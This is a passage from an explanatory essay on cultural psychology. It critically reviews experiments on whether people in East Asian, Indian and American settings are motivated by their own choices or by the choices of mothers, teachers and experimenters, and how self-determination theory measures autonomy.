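| Teacher, word puzzle | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

None of the figures for close children differs reliably from zero, and neither does the 0.3 for average children in the after-school courses. So even the children who felt closest to their mothers were at best about as motivated by their mothers' choices as by their own. None of the three studies showed the clear advantage for the mother's choice that Iyengar and Lepper found in San Francisco.

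The ratings also varied much more in the classes that had no choice. In the experiment with teachers, the standard deviation was 2.03 in the class whose teacher had supposedly chosen and 0.76 in the other class. The scale ran from 1 to 6, so with a standard deviation of 2.03, many children must have given ratings near one end or the other. Although the average was 4.00, some children seem to have been delighted with their teacher's choice and others to have hated it.

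Closeness to the mother or teacher, however, did not reliably affect how many words the children found. Close or not, they found more when they chose the puzzle themselves. Some of this advantage may have had little to do with motivation, since a child who picks the animal puzzle may well know a lot of words for animals.

### How far the Hong Kong results count against the American ones

Bao and Lam concluded that Iyengar and Lepper's account was true only of children who feel close to their mothers, and it may not hold even for them. Closeness can explain why a child might not mind losing a choice, but the children in San Francisco did better when their mothers chose. Even if all of them had been very close to their mothers, the Hong Kong figures would predict roughly equal results whether or not the children chose for themselves.

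The Hong Kong experiments have a serious weakness, however. Bao and Lam assigned whole classes to conditions rather than individual children, with only one class in each condition. Anything else that differed between the two classes, such as a tiring lesson beforehand or a teacher who liked word games, would look like an effect of choice. They adjusted the word scores for the children's earlier marks in Chinese, but couldn't adjust for every such difference. In the experiment with teachers, the two classes presumably had different homeroom teachers too. The finding about closeness is somewhat safer, because something that bored a whole class would affect children whether or not they were close to their mothers. But the classes that chose for themselves averaged about 5 out of 6, so the scale left little room for close children to show a preference for either arrangement.

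The instructions may also have made choice look more attractive. The experimenter told children who had no choice that other students had chosen for themselves, and told children who had a choice that some students had worked on puzzles picked by parents or teachers. Bao and Lam did this to make the children more aware of their situation. A child who might happily have done what their mother wanted could resent that others got to choose, and a child who got to choose could feel lucky.

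The children also differed. Those in San Francisco belonged to an ethnic minority and spoke one language at home and another at school. Hearing from their mothers during a task at an American school might have meant more to them than it would to children in Hong Kong, where most of their classmates also have Chinese mothers.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either of Iyengar and Lepper's experiments by late 2026, so it is hard to say whether the difference comes from the place, the procedure or chance. Bao and Lam's studies, the closest test with children, support the claim that a trusted person's choice can be as motivating as one's own, but not that it is more motivating.

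Adults can show a similar pattern without any difference in upbringing. Rentzelas had participants imagine belonging to a workplace group with either individualist or collectivist norms, with a fictional manager in the mother's role. People in individualist groups had more intrinsic motivation when they chose the task themselves, while people in collectivist groups had more when the manager either chose for them or gave them the choice. Since being given the choice also motivated people in collectivist groups, they may have been responding to the manager's involvement. That would also explain why the Asian American children liked hearing from their mothers but not from Ms Smith.

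If a few minutes of role-play can change whose choice motivates people, the children's behaviour may depend less on a fixed kind of self than on what people around them treat as normal. Rentzelas mentions the English football manager Brian Clough, who was famously autocratic but whose players were committed and hard-working. This is only an anecdote, but few people would attribute the players' commitment to an East Asian sense of self.

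### What effort shows about preference

According to The New York Times Book Review, Iyengar wrote that the Asian American children's preferences and their mothers' wishes "were practically one and the same". That would make each child like Ana, the student who is better off for meeting her family's expectation. But the experiments measured how well the children did, how long they kept going and how much they liked the task, not whether they would rather choose for themselves or have their mothers choose.

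People can work hard at something without wanting to do it. Deci's participants worked on the puzzle when he paid them, and then spent less of their own time on it. So how long the children played is better evidence of what they wanted than how many anagrams they solved. But a child can also keep playing out of guilt, or because they hope somebody will notice.

The pretended message made this harder to judge, because it implied that the child's mother knew about the game and might ask about it later. Ben, who follows his parents' expectation only to avoid the consequences of defying it, would try hard in that situation. Ms Smith could have checked for this by telling some of the children that their mothers would never find out how they did.

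Children who were happy to do what their mothers wanted could have had different reasons. A boy who would have picked the animal puzzles might hear that his mother wants him to do the ones about food. He may conclude that the food puzzles must be good, since his mother knows him and recommended them, and come to prefer them. Or he may still like the animal puzzles better but want to do what she asks, which is a relational preference. He is acting on a wish to please his mother only in the second case. In the first, he is taking useful advice that he might also have taken from a well-informed stranger. Asking the children to rank the puzzles before and after they heard from their mothers would have helped to distinguish the two cases.

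The icons in the mathematics game are better evidence in this respect, because classmates' advice about a game piece is of little use. The Asian American children still learned more when their classmates had picked the icons. That looks more like a wish to belong, or at least enjoyment of belonging. It could also be a desire not to let the class down.

Bao and Lam did ask children how much they liked what their mothers had chosen, which is closer to a measure of preference. But a child who loves their mother may be reluctant to say that her choice was boring, especially on a questionnaire that calls it the puzzle "chosen by your mother". In both word-puzzle experiments, closeness raised the ratings of the puzzle someone else had chosen but made no reliable difference to the number of words children found. This could be because some children rated the puzzle highly out of loyalty, or because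 they really enjoyed it more but enjoyment had little effect on finding words. Samples of 58 and 48 children are too small to tell.

Alyssa Fu and Hazel Markus (2014) examined pressure more directly in *My Mother and Me*, which studied American high school students. They found that after a failure, Asian American students were more motivated by their mothers than European American students were. The Asian American students also reported more pressure from their mothers, but for them pressure was not associated with a more strained relationship. This fits Ana better than Ben, since someone who works only to escape a penalty will often come to resent the person who imposes it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a student can regard pressure as a normal part of being loved and still wish there were less of it. A student who thinks about her mother after a failure may also be either hoping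 to make her proud or dreading having to tell her.

The stakes in most of these studies were also tiny. In the earlier example, medicine started 2 points behind music, so Ana had to gain more than 2 points from pleasing her family to be better off studying it. Few children can have much preferred animal puzzles to food puzzles. If the gap is only 0.1 points, a very slight wish to please their mothers would outweigh it. So even if Iyengar's reading is right, the children's behaviour doesn't show that they would be content to let their mothers choose a career for them ten years later.

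The after-school courses in Hong Kong come closest to such a decision, since a child might have to spend every week at a karate class they never asked for. When mothers chose the course, children who felt close to them were about as keen on it as children who had picked their own. Their mothers may have chosen well, or the children may have come to accept their mothers' choices as their own. Bao and Lam believed the second explanation, but none of the three studies measured whether this happened.

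## Can a person act freely on someone else's choice?

Bao and Lam took the idea that children can accept their mothers' choices as their own from self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, people everywhere need autonomy, along with competence and close relationships, and do badly without it. Because autonomy sounds like an American ideal rather than a universal need, the plausibility of this claim depends heavily on what Deci and Ryan mean by the word.

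Chirkov and Ryan (2001) use "autonomy" to mean fully endorsing what one does, and distinguish it from independence, which means not relying on others. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024) make the same distinction in their review of research on adolescents. A teenager whose parents throw her out becomes independent, but hardly autonomous. If she lets her sister pick her courses because she trusts her sister's judgement, she can be autonomous while relying on someone else. Having a choice isn't enough for autonomy either, since a person may dislike all the options.

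On this definition, a student who studies medicine because their parents want it can be acting freely. Bao and Lam mention Confucius, who concluded at seventy that he could follow his heart's wishes without breaking any norms.

### How a demand becomes one's own

Internalisation is the process of coming to accept an outside demand as one's own reason for acting. Bao and Lam measured it by asking pupils why they did their schoolwork. The lowest level is external motivation, as in "because my homeroom teacher monitors me". A pupil who gives this reason would presumably stop working if the teacher stopped monitoring them.

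Introjected motivation is partly internalised. The pupil no longer needs a teacher to apply the pressure, because guilt, anxiety or pride does it instead. Bao and Lam's example is "because I want my classmates to think that I am smart". With identified motivation, the pupil accepts that the work is worth doing: "because it is important to study new things". Finally, a pupil with intrinsic motivation does the work "because it is fun to learn". (Intrinsic motivation doesn't have to start with a demand at all, since people also enjoy things that nobody asked them to do. Some researchers add an integrated level, at which a person has thought the demand over and made it fit with their other values.)

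The same person can have several of these motives at once. Researchers therefore ask people to rate each kind of reason and combine the ratings into a Relative Autonomy Index:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose Ana and Ben both study medicine because their families expect it. Each rates four reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Reason for studying medicine | Weight | Ana | Ben |
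|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy it | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Doing what my family hopes for is important to me | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| I would feel guilty if I didn't | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| My parents would stop supporting me | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Relative Autonomy Index** | | **8** | **−5** |

Ana's score is 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 8, and Ben's is 6 + 2 − 5 − 8 = −5, on a scale from −15 to 15. They enjoy medicine equally and obey the same wish, but Ana mostly endorses what she is doing, while Ben mostly feels pushed into it. The index also includes Ben's guilt, which he would still feel if he could choose in secret.

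### Endorsement in four countries

If autonomy were the same as individualism, people should feel most autonomous when acting individualistically. Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues tested this in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003) with 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Participants rated their reasons for following various practices, some individualistic and some collectivistic. *Culture, Personal Autonomy and Individualism* (Chirkov, 2008) reports the average autonomy scores. Each column covers six practices, and its heading gives one of them.

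| | Having one's own identity | Keeping harmony in a group | Competing with others | Sacrificing self-interest for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5.48 | 4.47 | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Russia | 5.18 | 4.13 | 2.80 | 2.87 |
| Turkey | 5.41 | 5.44 | 3.81 | 2.30 |
| United States | 4.62 | 3.65 | 0.69 | −0.71 |

People in all four countries reported keeping harmony quite willingly, so a practice can be collectivistic and still autonomous. Only the Americans reported more pressure than endorsement for sacrificing themselves for a group, which is roughly what Markus and Kitayama would expect. But the Koreans were also much more willing to cultivate their own identity than to make sacrifices, and they scored higher than the Americans on both. Comparisons between countries may partly reflect how people use rating scales, so the differences within each country are more reliable evidence.

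In every country, people with higher autonomy scores also had greater well-being. This supports the theory, though causation could run the other way, since contented people may find it easier to think of good reasons for what they do.

Bao and Lam looked at motivation instead of well-being. In the fourth of their studies, 99 fifth-graders in Hong Kong rated 20 reasons for doing schoolwork, their closeness to their homeroom teacher, and their effort and attention in class. Pupils with higher autonomy scores were more motivated, whether or not they felt close to the teacher. An increase of one standard deviation in autonomy was associated with an increase in motivation of about 0.42 standard deviations among distant pupils and 0.35 among close ones, and the difference between those figures was not statistically reliable. In Bao and Lam's earlier experiments, by contrast, getting to choose made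 little difference to children who felt close to the person choosing. So choice and autonomy seem to be different, and a child may need autonomy without needing to make the choice.

The pupils in the fourth study were rating ordinary schoolwork, so their answers can't show that the children who were close to their mothers in the earlier experiments had endorsed their mothers' choices. A pupil who agrees that learning is fun and important is quite likely to say that they try hard in class, so some of the correlation between these answers may come from the similarity of the questions.

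### Indians who worked longer when told what to do

Tripathi, Cervone and Savani (2018), in *Are the Motivational Effects of Autonomy-Supportive Conditions Universal?*, got a very different result by measuring behaviour. They recruited 106 Indian and 106 white American professionals, mostly men, through multinational companies and alumni networks. The unpaid volunteers went online and judged which poster was better in up to 30 pairs of environmental posters. They had up to an hour and could leave at any time by clicking a button.

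One group read instructions headed "It's your choice!", with phrases such as "if you want" and "you might". A second group read that they "should" look carefully at each poster and make a sound decision. A third group read instructions with neither kind of wording.

On average, Americans kept going more than three times as long when the instructions emphasised choice rather than obligation, while Indians kept going more than five times as long when the instructions emphasised obligation. With the choice wording, all but one of the Americans lasted longer than every Indian. With the obligation wording, every Indian lasted longer than all but eight of the Americans. The wording shifted the results by more than 2.7 standard deviations in each group, a very large effect for a few sentences of instructions.

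Tripathi and colleagues concluded that autonomy support motivates Americans and demotivates Indians. But participants whose instructions mentioned neither choice nor obligation behaved much like those who read that it was their choice. Mentioning choice therefore did little to discourage Indians compared with not mentioning it, whereas mentioning obligation made Indians stay and Americans leave. Tripathi and colleagues reply that participants probably also inferred they were free when the instructions contained no orders.

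The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Tripathi and colleagues checked it by splitting their sample randomly in two and finding the same pattern in both halves, but any flaw in the recruitment or procedure would affect both halves equally. In an earlier experiment, they showed participants words related to autonomy or constraint before asking them to solve everyday problems, and Indians were about equally motivated either way.

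They also ran a second study, asking 40 Americans and 52 Indians on a crowdsourcing site which instructions would get people to spend longer on the task. Among the Americans, 85% picked the choice wording, and some found the obligation wording "too bossy". Among the Indians, 62% picked the obligation wording, often because they thought following instructions led to better work. This fits the first study, but the difference is much smaller, and more than a third of the Indians disagreed with the majority.

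Whether this contradicts self-determination theory depends on how people took the obligation wording. Supporters of the theory claim that controlling words such as "should" and "must" reduce motivation, which was plainly wrong for the Indians. Their more basic claim is that people need to endorse what they do. An Indian engineer who reads that he should examine each poster may think this a reasonable request from someone who takes the work seriously, and be glad to help. Or he may feel that he can't decently leave. Tripathi and colleagues didn't ask participants why they kept going, but they did ask about mood. The wording made no reliable difference to mood in either country, so the Indians who worked longest at least showed no sign of being miserable.

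### The same teacher, seen from two countries

In *The Chinese Classroom Paradox*, Zhou, Lam and Chan asked children how it feels when a teacher tells them what to do. According to self-determination theory, controlling teaching should harm learning. Many observers have described Chinese teachers as controlling, yet Chinese pupils do very well in international tests. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the pupils didn't feel controlled.

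The researchers described two situations to 158 fifth-graders in the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang and 115 in Indiana. In one, a teacher keeps a pupil after school to finish overdue work. In the other, a teacher makes a pupil who spells badly repeat exercises, and rewards improvement. The Chinese version of this second situation was about writing characters instead of spelling. The children rated how strongly they would feel each of twelve emotions if their own teacher did this.

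The American pupils said they would feel more controlled and hurt than the Chinese pupils did, by about a third of a standard deviation. The two groups showed no reliable difference in how loved and cared for they would feel. Closeness to the teacher mattered more than country. Pupils who felt distant from their teacher scored more than half a standard deviation higher on feeling controlled and hurt than those who felt close, and this gap was about the same size in both countries.

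So the same order can be more or less controlling depending on who hears it and who gives it. This makes it more plausible that Tripathi and colleagues' Indian participants didn't mind the word "should". But it explains only part of the paradox. The Chinese pupils reported being 0.36 points more motivated on a six-point scale, and their weaker feelings of being controlled accounted for 0.08 points of that.

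### Can the theory fail?

Tripathi and colleagues expected defenders of the theory to reply that the Indian participants had internalised the obligation and so felt autonomous. They objected that this reply could make the theory "impervious to disproof". If defenders treat hard work under orders as proof that someone has internalised the orders, then evidence that people obey happily can't count against the claim that everyone needs autonomy.

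The objection is fair against anyone who infers endorsement from effort, but it is weaker when researchers measure endorsement separately. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013) did this in *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*. They asked 573 tenth-graders in Shanghai and a rural area to say who in their family decided each of 24 matters, such as how to spend pocket money or whether to take after-school courses. The students then rated their reasons for going along with their parents on the matters where the parents had most say, and their reasons for deciding the other matters themselves.

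Who made the decisions had practically no relationship with students' well-being, but students who endorsed their parents' decisions more, relative to how pressured they felt, had higher self-esteem, more energy and fewer symptoms of depression. This was equally true of students with strongly and weakly collectivistic values. If students who gave in to pressure had fared as well as those who obeyed willingly, it would have been hard to maintain the theory's claim that Chinese adolescents need autonomy.

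When Chen and colleagues analysed the motives separately, however, external pressure to obey was linked to lower well-being, while valuing the parents' decisions was linked to higher well-being only indirectly, through the students' sense that their psychological needs were being met. The combined score may therefore mostly reflect the harm of pressure rather than the benefit of willing obedience. More recent researchers also keep the two apart. In a meta-analysis across cultures, Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2025) treated supporting a child's autonomy and controlling the child psychologically as separate kinds of parenting. In Singapore, a study described in NIE's *How parents and teachers shape students’ motivation through autonomy support* (2026) estimated an overall level of self-determination and a separate level for each motive. Wong Zi Yang, one of the researchers, said that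 earlier studies had disagreed about how autonomy support relates to pressured motives.

Measuring endorsement independently also requires the right questions. Bradshaw and Ryan defend the theory in *Autonomy Deeply Considered* (2026) but concede that a few questionnaire items can't capture its full concept of autonomy. The introjected items are a particular problem. The index subtracts introjected motivation, which Chirkov defines as acting to get approval or avoid guilt, but someone with a relational preference may want her parents' approval more than anything. If Ana rated approval at 6 and the importance of her family's hopes at only 3, her score would fall from 8 to 1, although she would still be getting what she most wanted.

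Wanting to please others seems to relate to intrinsic motivation differently across cultures. Bao and Lam cite research by Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar in which wanting to please the teacher went with slightly less intrinsic motivation among white American pupils (a correlation of −0.14) and slightly more among Chinese pupils (0.15). In Chen and colleagues' data, students' following their parents out of guilt or shame correlated more strongly with valuing their parents' decisions (0.43) than with external pressure (0.27). An index that adds scores for valuing parents' decisions and subtracts scores for guilt or shame treats the two motives as opposites, which they don't seem to have been for these students.

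A better test would be to repeat the poster experiment and ask people privately, as they left, why they had stayed. If the Indians in the obligation group said that the work seemed worthwhile, the theory could still be right, but its advice to avoid the word "should" would have to be dropped. If they said they had felt trapped, but were as content and as willing to come back as anyone else, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

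### Which of the four readings can it detect?

The theory is most useful for identifying compliance under pressure. Ben's low score indicates that he chose medicine under pressure, which the choice alone doesn't show. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is the kind of obedience associated with lower well-being.

A high score is harder to interpret. A student with a relational preference would be expected to score high, but so would one who has come to love medicine, or one who takes no pleasure in pleasing anyone but believes that children owe it to their families to meet such expectations. All three endorse what they are doing, but only the first is necessarily better off because of the family's expectation. For example, someone who willingly gives up weekends to help in the family shop may still wish the family could afford to hire staff.

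The index also cannot show whether the link between a person's preferences and choices is weak. Tomio, the guest who would rather his host chose the sandwich, could sincerely endorse accepting whatever he is given. His score would then be the same whether he got the turkey he likes or something he strongly dislikes.

On the constitutive view, the idea of internalisation is questionable because it assumes that a person gradually takes in a demand from outside. Bao and Lam suggest that a child with an interdependent self may never have seen their mother as outside the self. Such a child would agree that doing what their mother wants is important to them, but so would a child who came to that view slowly, after years of arguments.

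## Do people everywhere choose what they like best?

Researchers can test whether people choose what they like best by having them rate several things and then take one. This is more direct than asking people why they go along with others, which doesn't reveal whether they end up with what they like. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, tried this test with students in Mumbai and northern California. The Californians usually took the thing they had rated highest. The Mumbai students did so less often, although they seemed to form likes and dislikes just as easily.

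Since this method compares each student's choices with that student's own ratings, it matters much less if Indians and Americans use rating scales differently.

### Two ideas of acting well

Economists who infer preferences from choices often assume that people have stable preferences before they choose, while decision theorists tend to think that people construct them on the spot. On either view, a person who can have any pen should take the one they like best. Savani and colleagues suspected that this assumption reflects an ideal held in the places where economics and psychology began.

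In 2003 Markus and Kitayama distinguished two models of agency, which are shared and mostly unspoken ideas about how a good person acts. In the disjoint model, which is widespread in North America, good actions are independent of other people and express one's own preferences and goals. In the conjoint model, good actions are "responsive to obligations and expectations of others, roles, and situations". People who live by the conjoint model may have strong tastes, but acting well sometimes means not acting on them.

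Markus and Schwartz (2010), in *Does Choice Mean Freedom and Well-Being?*, compare how American and Japanese parents treat children's preferences. American parents who want a small child in bed may offer a choice between going now and having a bath first, which gives the child practice at having preferences and acting on them. A Japanese mother typically works out which food or clothes are best for her child and arranges them without asking what the child would like.

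Savani and colleagues expected to find the conjoint model in India. They cite research by Miller and Bersoff in which Americans felt more responsible for helping people they liked, while Indians felt obliged to help whether they liked the person or not. Some Indian philosophers have taught that freedom comes from having no preferences, rather than from acting on them. Residents of a middle-class neighbourhood in Baroda told an ethnographer that choosing and consuming were central to their social lives but had little to do with who they really were.

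Models of agency, like the practices that Kitayama and colleagues describe, belong to a society rather than to individuals, so researchers do not score individuals on them. Savani and colleagues therefore inferred from the students' choices that those who passed over their favourite pens held a conjoint model. They did not check this separately.

### Cups, umbrellas and pens

The Mumbai students had plenty of experience shopping. They attended prestigious colleges, came from middle- and upper-class families, watched MTV and had spending money worth about $250 a month at American prices.

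In the first study, students rated pictures of 72 everyday items, such as cups, shirts and umbrellas, on a scale of 1 to 4, and then rated them all again. In the second, students chose one item from each of 36 groups of four. In the third, 30 students from each country rated 64 items and then said which one they would take from each of 16 groups. Finally, 49 Californians and 60 Mumbai students rated five black gel pens on six questions, such as how well each pen wrote, and picked one to keep.

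| | California | Mumbai |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to rate an item | 1.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Items given the same rating twice | 63% | 60% |
| Average time to choose from four items | 3.8 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Hypothetical choices that matched the top rating | 73% | 63% |
| Students who took their top-rated pen | 84% | 62% |

The differences in the first two rows are too small to be reliable. Savani and colleagues took the slower choices in Mumbai as a sign that choosing involved more than consulting one's likes. To check that the Indians weren't just slow, they timed other Mumbai students at picking out the only pair of shoes without laces. This took about a second less than choosing a pair for themselves. But almost anybody would find it easier to spot missing laces than to decide which shoes they want, and no Americans did this task for comparison.

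The mismatch between ratings and choices is stronger evidence. It appeared with both the pictures and the real pens, though the samples were small. The gap with real pens was 22 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be from about 6 to 38.

### Could the ratings be at fault?

Savani and colleagues checked whether the ratings captured the Indians' tastes less accurately, which would make the Indians seem to ignore their preferences even when they chose what they liked best. The six answers about each pen agreed with one another equally well in both countries. The Indians also distinguished more sharply between the pens, so they weren't indifferent. Another possibility was that they politely avoided the most valuable pen, so in a further study 102 Indian students estimated what each pen cost. How much they liked the pens predicted which one they took, but their cost estimates didn't,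 and 67% took their favourite.

Six answers given together can't show whether a student still felt the same way a minute later. The pictures are more helpful because students in the two countries repeated their ratings about equally often. Even so, both groups changed their ratings of more than a third of the pictures within a single session, so some of the mismatches between ratings and choices must have come from wavering rather than from a decision to set a preference aside.

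Students often give several items in a group the same top rating on a four-point scale, which makes it easier to match the top rating by luck. Savani and colleagues therefore also ranked each group from 1 (most liked) to 4, averaging the ranks of tied items. Random choices would have an average rank of 2.5, while the Californians averaged 2.19 and the Indians 2.36, so the ratings were a rough guide to hypothetical choices in both places. Ties push the average towards 2.5, so if the Californians had more of them, their choices would have seemed less consistent with their ratings than they were. Choices followed ratings much more closely with the real pens. Random choice from five would give an average rank of 3, but the Californians averaged 1.27 and the Indians 1.72.

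### Having a pen taken away

Savani and colleagues also tested whether students minded not getting to choose. According to reactance theory, people who lose a freedom want it back, and so come to dislike whatever they get instead of their choice. Some students chose a pen and rated it. Others chose one, but the experimenter apologised, said it was the last of its kind and gave them a different one. These replacements were mostly the same pens that other students had freely chosen.

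The Californians liked the replacements about one standard deviation less than pens they had chosen, while the Mumbai students liked both equally. The same thing happened in another experiment when the experimenter picked a pen and said, "Here, I choose this pen for you." According to Markus and Schwartz, many of the Americans felt they had lost a right to express their preference, while the Indians seemed to assume that the experimenter needed the pen for something. The Indians differed from the Asian American children in San Francisco, who did worst when a stranger chose for them.

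As in the anagram experiment, the Californians may just have liked their own choices better because those choices suited them. Savani and colleagues set this aside by following an earlier argument that people who glance at five pens for a few seconds choose more or less at random. That is awkward for researchers who also argue that Americans choose what they like. And if Indians are less guided by liking, their own picks will suit them only slightly better than somebody else's. They could then rate the two about equally even if they valued choosing as much as the Californians did. (A clerical error also gave the two countries different rating scales in the first of these experiments, though not in the second.)

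People from more interdependent cultures can resent a restriction. Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2015), in *Observing the restriction of another person*, asked people in Salzburg to imagine that a company had refused them a job interview for no apparent reason. Arab immigrants and German-speaking participants reacted equally strongly, averaging 4.32 and 4.31 out of 5. When they imagined this happening to a friend, the immigrants averaged 4.65 and the German speakers 4.01. The situations were imagined, and scores so near the top of the scale could hide a difference between the groups. But a job matters much more than a pen, so the Mumbai students' calm about pens is little evidence of how they would feel about losing a career they wanted.

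### Were the Indians pleasing their friends?

If the Mumbai students passed over their favourites to please other people, then making them think about other people should have weakened the link between ratings and choices. Savani and colleagues tried this in five follow-up studies:

- Students circled either "I" or "we" in a story before rating and choosing.
- They described either their own preferences or their friends'.
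- They rated and chose either alone or while a friend monitored them.
- They chose pens either alone or in pairs with a friend.
- They chose a pen either for themselves while alone or for a friend who was watching.

None of this made a reliable difference. Savani and colleagues had been looking for a stronger link, because Japanese participants in earlier experiments had justified their choices only after thinking about others, but they didn't find one.

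This counts against the idea that Indians give up what they like whenever other people are around. But a friend in the room may have no opinion about gel pens, so there may be no expectation to meet. The result can be different when other people do have opinions. Savani and colleagues mention a study in which Indian women chose different clothes when the researchers brought up the expectations of their friends and family.

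Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015), in *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self*, later changed the link between preference and choice by telling participants what most people thought. They first asked 98 Americans and 90 Indians how most people in their society would view Rita, a young professional. One version of Rita chooses clothes, food and music only by what she likes. The other also considers practicality and how people will view her choices. In both countries, participants expected the second Rita to get slightly more approval (6.00 versus 5.54 on a seven-point scale), so Indians don't seem to have a norm that Americans lack. But when the researchers told participants that most people approved, or disapproved, of choosing by preference, only the Indians adjusted their choices.

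So some Indians follow their likes or set them aside depending on what they think others approve of. Because the experiment recorded only their choices, it can't show whether they were more like Ana or Ben.

A subtler version of the experiment is less convincing. Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues tried to make students at Stanford and in Bangalore feel watched by showing them drawings of smiling and frowning eyes during the choice task. The eyes reduced the match between ratings and choices only among the Indian students. It would be odd if drawn eyes had an effect that a real friend looking on did not. Without the eyes, there was no reliable difference between the two countries, so this experiment did not reproduce the gap found in 2008.

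*Do You Always Choose What You Like?* (2017) describes a similar experiment in Japan with the opposite result. Japanese students were less likely than students at Columbia University in New York to choose what they liked when there were no drawings, but matched the Americans when there were. The paper's explanation is that social cues bring Japanese people's own tastes to mind but make Indians think about what others expect. This could be right, but it came after the results. If the same cue can strengthen the link between liking and choosing in one interdependent culture and weaken it in another, then interdependence alone doesn't predict how people will choose.

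### Selecting without choosing

People may also fail to act on a preference because they don't see that they are choosing. In an experiment in *What counts as a choice?* (Savani, Markus and colleagues, 2010), participants carried out twelve small actions that each involved alternatives, such as picking one of four empty cubicles to sit in or one of several forms to fill out. Markus and Schwartz report that the Americans thought they had made about eight choices, and the Indians fewer than four. Indians who had spent longer in the United States gave answers closer to the Americans'.

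Savani's doctoral thesis, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), describes related studies in which Americans recalled making more choices during their day than Indians did, and counted more choices when watching a video of a man spending time in his apartment. With important real-life decisions, Americans were even more likely to see a choice, and Indians even less likely. That would matter for the medical student, because someone who doesn't think of a career as a choice has no particular reason to ask which career they would like.

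In the last of these studies, 90 Americans and 128 Indians recalled either personal actions or actions that involved responding to other people, and marked which ones were choices. The Americans counted 83% of the personal actions and 82% of the responses to others as choices. The Indians counted 61% and 71%. This fits the conjoint model, in which responding to someone is a way of exercising agency rather than giving it up.

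The Indian result didn't hold up, however, when *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 well-known psychology studies in many countries, tested it again. The 122 participants in Indian university laboratories saw a choice in 63% of both personal and interpersonal actions. Across all the university laboratories, 3,506 participants saw a choice in 74% of personal actions and 82% of interpersonal ones. So people in general may see slightly more choice in how they respond to others, but there is no good evidence that this is specific to Indians.

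*Many Labs 2* did not retest the main claim, that Americans see more choices than Indians do. FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists a 2019 attempt that succeeded, with averages almost identical to the original ones, and a student project that failed. It also lists two attempts to recalculate the results from the original data, one of which mostly worked, while the other reproduced only two of the five claims it checked. The main claim has some support, but it is less secure than the original five studies suggested.

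People outside India can also feel that they have no choice. *Does Deciding Among Morally Relevant Options Feel Like Making a Choice?* argues that morality limits people's sense of choice, so they can pick one of several options without feeling that they chose it. A student who believes that a good child studies medicine might say "I had no choice" even if nobody pressured them.

### Working-class Americans

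The Americans in most of these experiments were students at selective universities. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010), in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, compared middle-class and working-class white Americans, defined by whether they had a four-year college degree. After a survey, an experimenter offered each of 89 adults a pen as a thank-you gift and said they could have it or look at the other options in a drawer. Among the working-class participants, 75% took the offered pen, compared with 52% of the middle-class participants.

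Part of the difference may come from how much control people have at work. Working-class participants had less say in how they did their jobs, and participants with more say were more likely to ask to see the drawer. The number of choices people reported making in daily life didn't predict whether they asked. Stephens and colleagues suggest that working-class life encourages people to attend to others, so that accepting a gift graciously can matter more than getting the nicest pen. But some participants may have been more deferential towards a researcher, or less willing to make a fuss over a pen.

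Stephens and colleagues had 65 women watch someone else try on a shirt, to remove the pressure of dealing with the experimenter directly. The working-class women liked the shirt better when the wearer had accepted it from the experimenter than when she had chosen it herself. This makes politeness a less likely explanation, though only 28 of the women were working-class.

Working-class Americans tend to view choice positively. When 787 white undergraduates wrote down words they associated with choice, positive words far outnumbered negative ones whether or not the students' parents had a degree. The working-class students, whose parents had no degree, mentioned difficulty and fear somewhat more often than the others, and freedom somewhat less. Stephens and colleagues point out that a bad choice tends to have worse consequences for people with less money.

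These results make it harder to attribute the Mumbai students' behaviour to something uniquely Indian or Asian. They also show that whether someone acts on a preference can depend on the negative consequences that choosing usually has for them. Markus and Schwartz describe how, after Hurricane Katrina, people far from New Orleans decided that those who stayed behind had "chosen" to, though many had no means of leaving.

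### How much a choice reveals

Suppose 100 students in California and 100 in Mumbai each take home one of five pens, and an observer assumes that each student took their favourite. On the 2008 figures, the observer would be wrong for 16 of the Californians and 38 of the Mumbai students. Random guesses would be wrong for 80 in each group. Choices are therefore useful evidence of preference in both places, but they are less reliable among the Mumbai students.

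Watching more choices won't necessarily solve this. If students depart from their likes at random, the departures will cancel out and their tastes will become clear. But if a student regularly passes over the cup she likes for a more practical one, the observer will become surer with each choice that she likes practical cups. This is a real possibility, since Savani and colleagues mention research in which practicality predicted Indians' choices better than Americans'. They recommend measuring preferences and choices separately.

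Still, a student who takes the practical cup may be getting what she prefers. Savani and colleagues asked students how much they *liked* each item, not which one they judged best overall. Someone can love the look of a glass cup but judge a steel one better because it won't break. The 2008 studies are therefore better evidence that liking is weakly linked to choice than that preference is. This is less of a problem for the pens, which differed little in practicality and were rated partly on how well they wrote. Asking students which pen they most wanted to end up with would have made the result much easier to interpret.

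Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to everyday purchases by educated young people in cities. But they also cite a 1995 survey about marriage, in which about half of the Indians said they would marry someone who met all their requirements but whom they did not love, compared with 5% of the Americans. A person who cares more about kindness and family than about love could still prefer that spouse.

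If a student doesn't see choosing a career as a way to express their tastes, a passing remark about music, like Tomio's remark about turkey, may be better evidence of what they like than their application to medical school.

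## Is choosing what the majority chooses a taste or a precaution?

Before Savani and colleagues, Kim and Markus (1999) studied culture by giving away pens. In *Deviance or uniqueness, harmony or conformity?*, they offered travellers a choice of colours and found that European Americans tended to take an uncommon one, while East Asians tended to take a common one. They concluded that people in the two cultures had different tastes. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues later argued that Japanese and American tastes were much the same, and that Japanese people took the common colour to avoid offending anyone.

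### Squares, pens and advertisements

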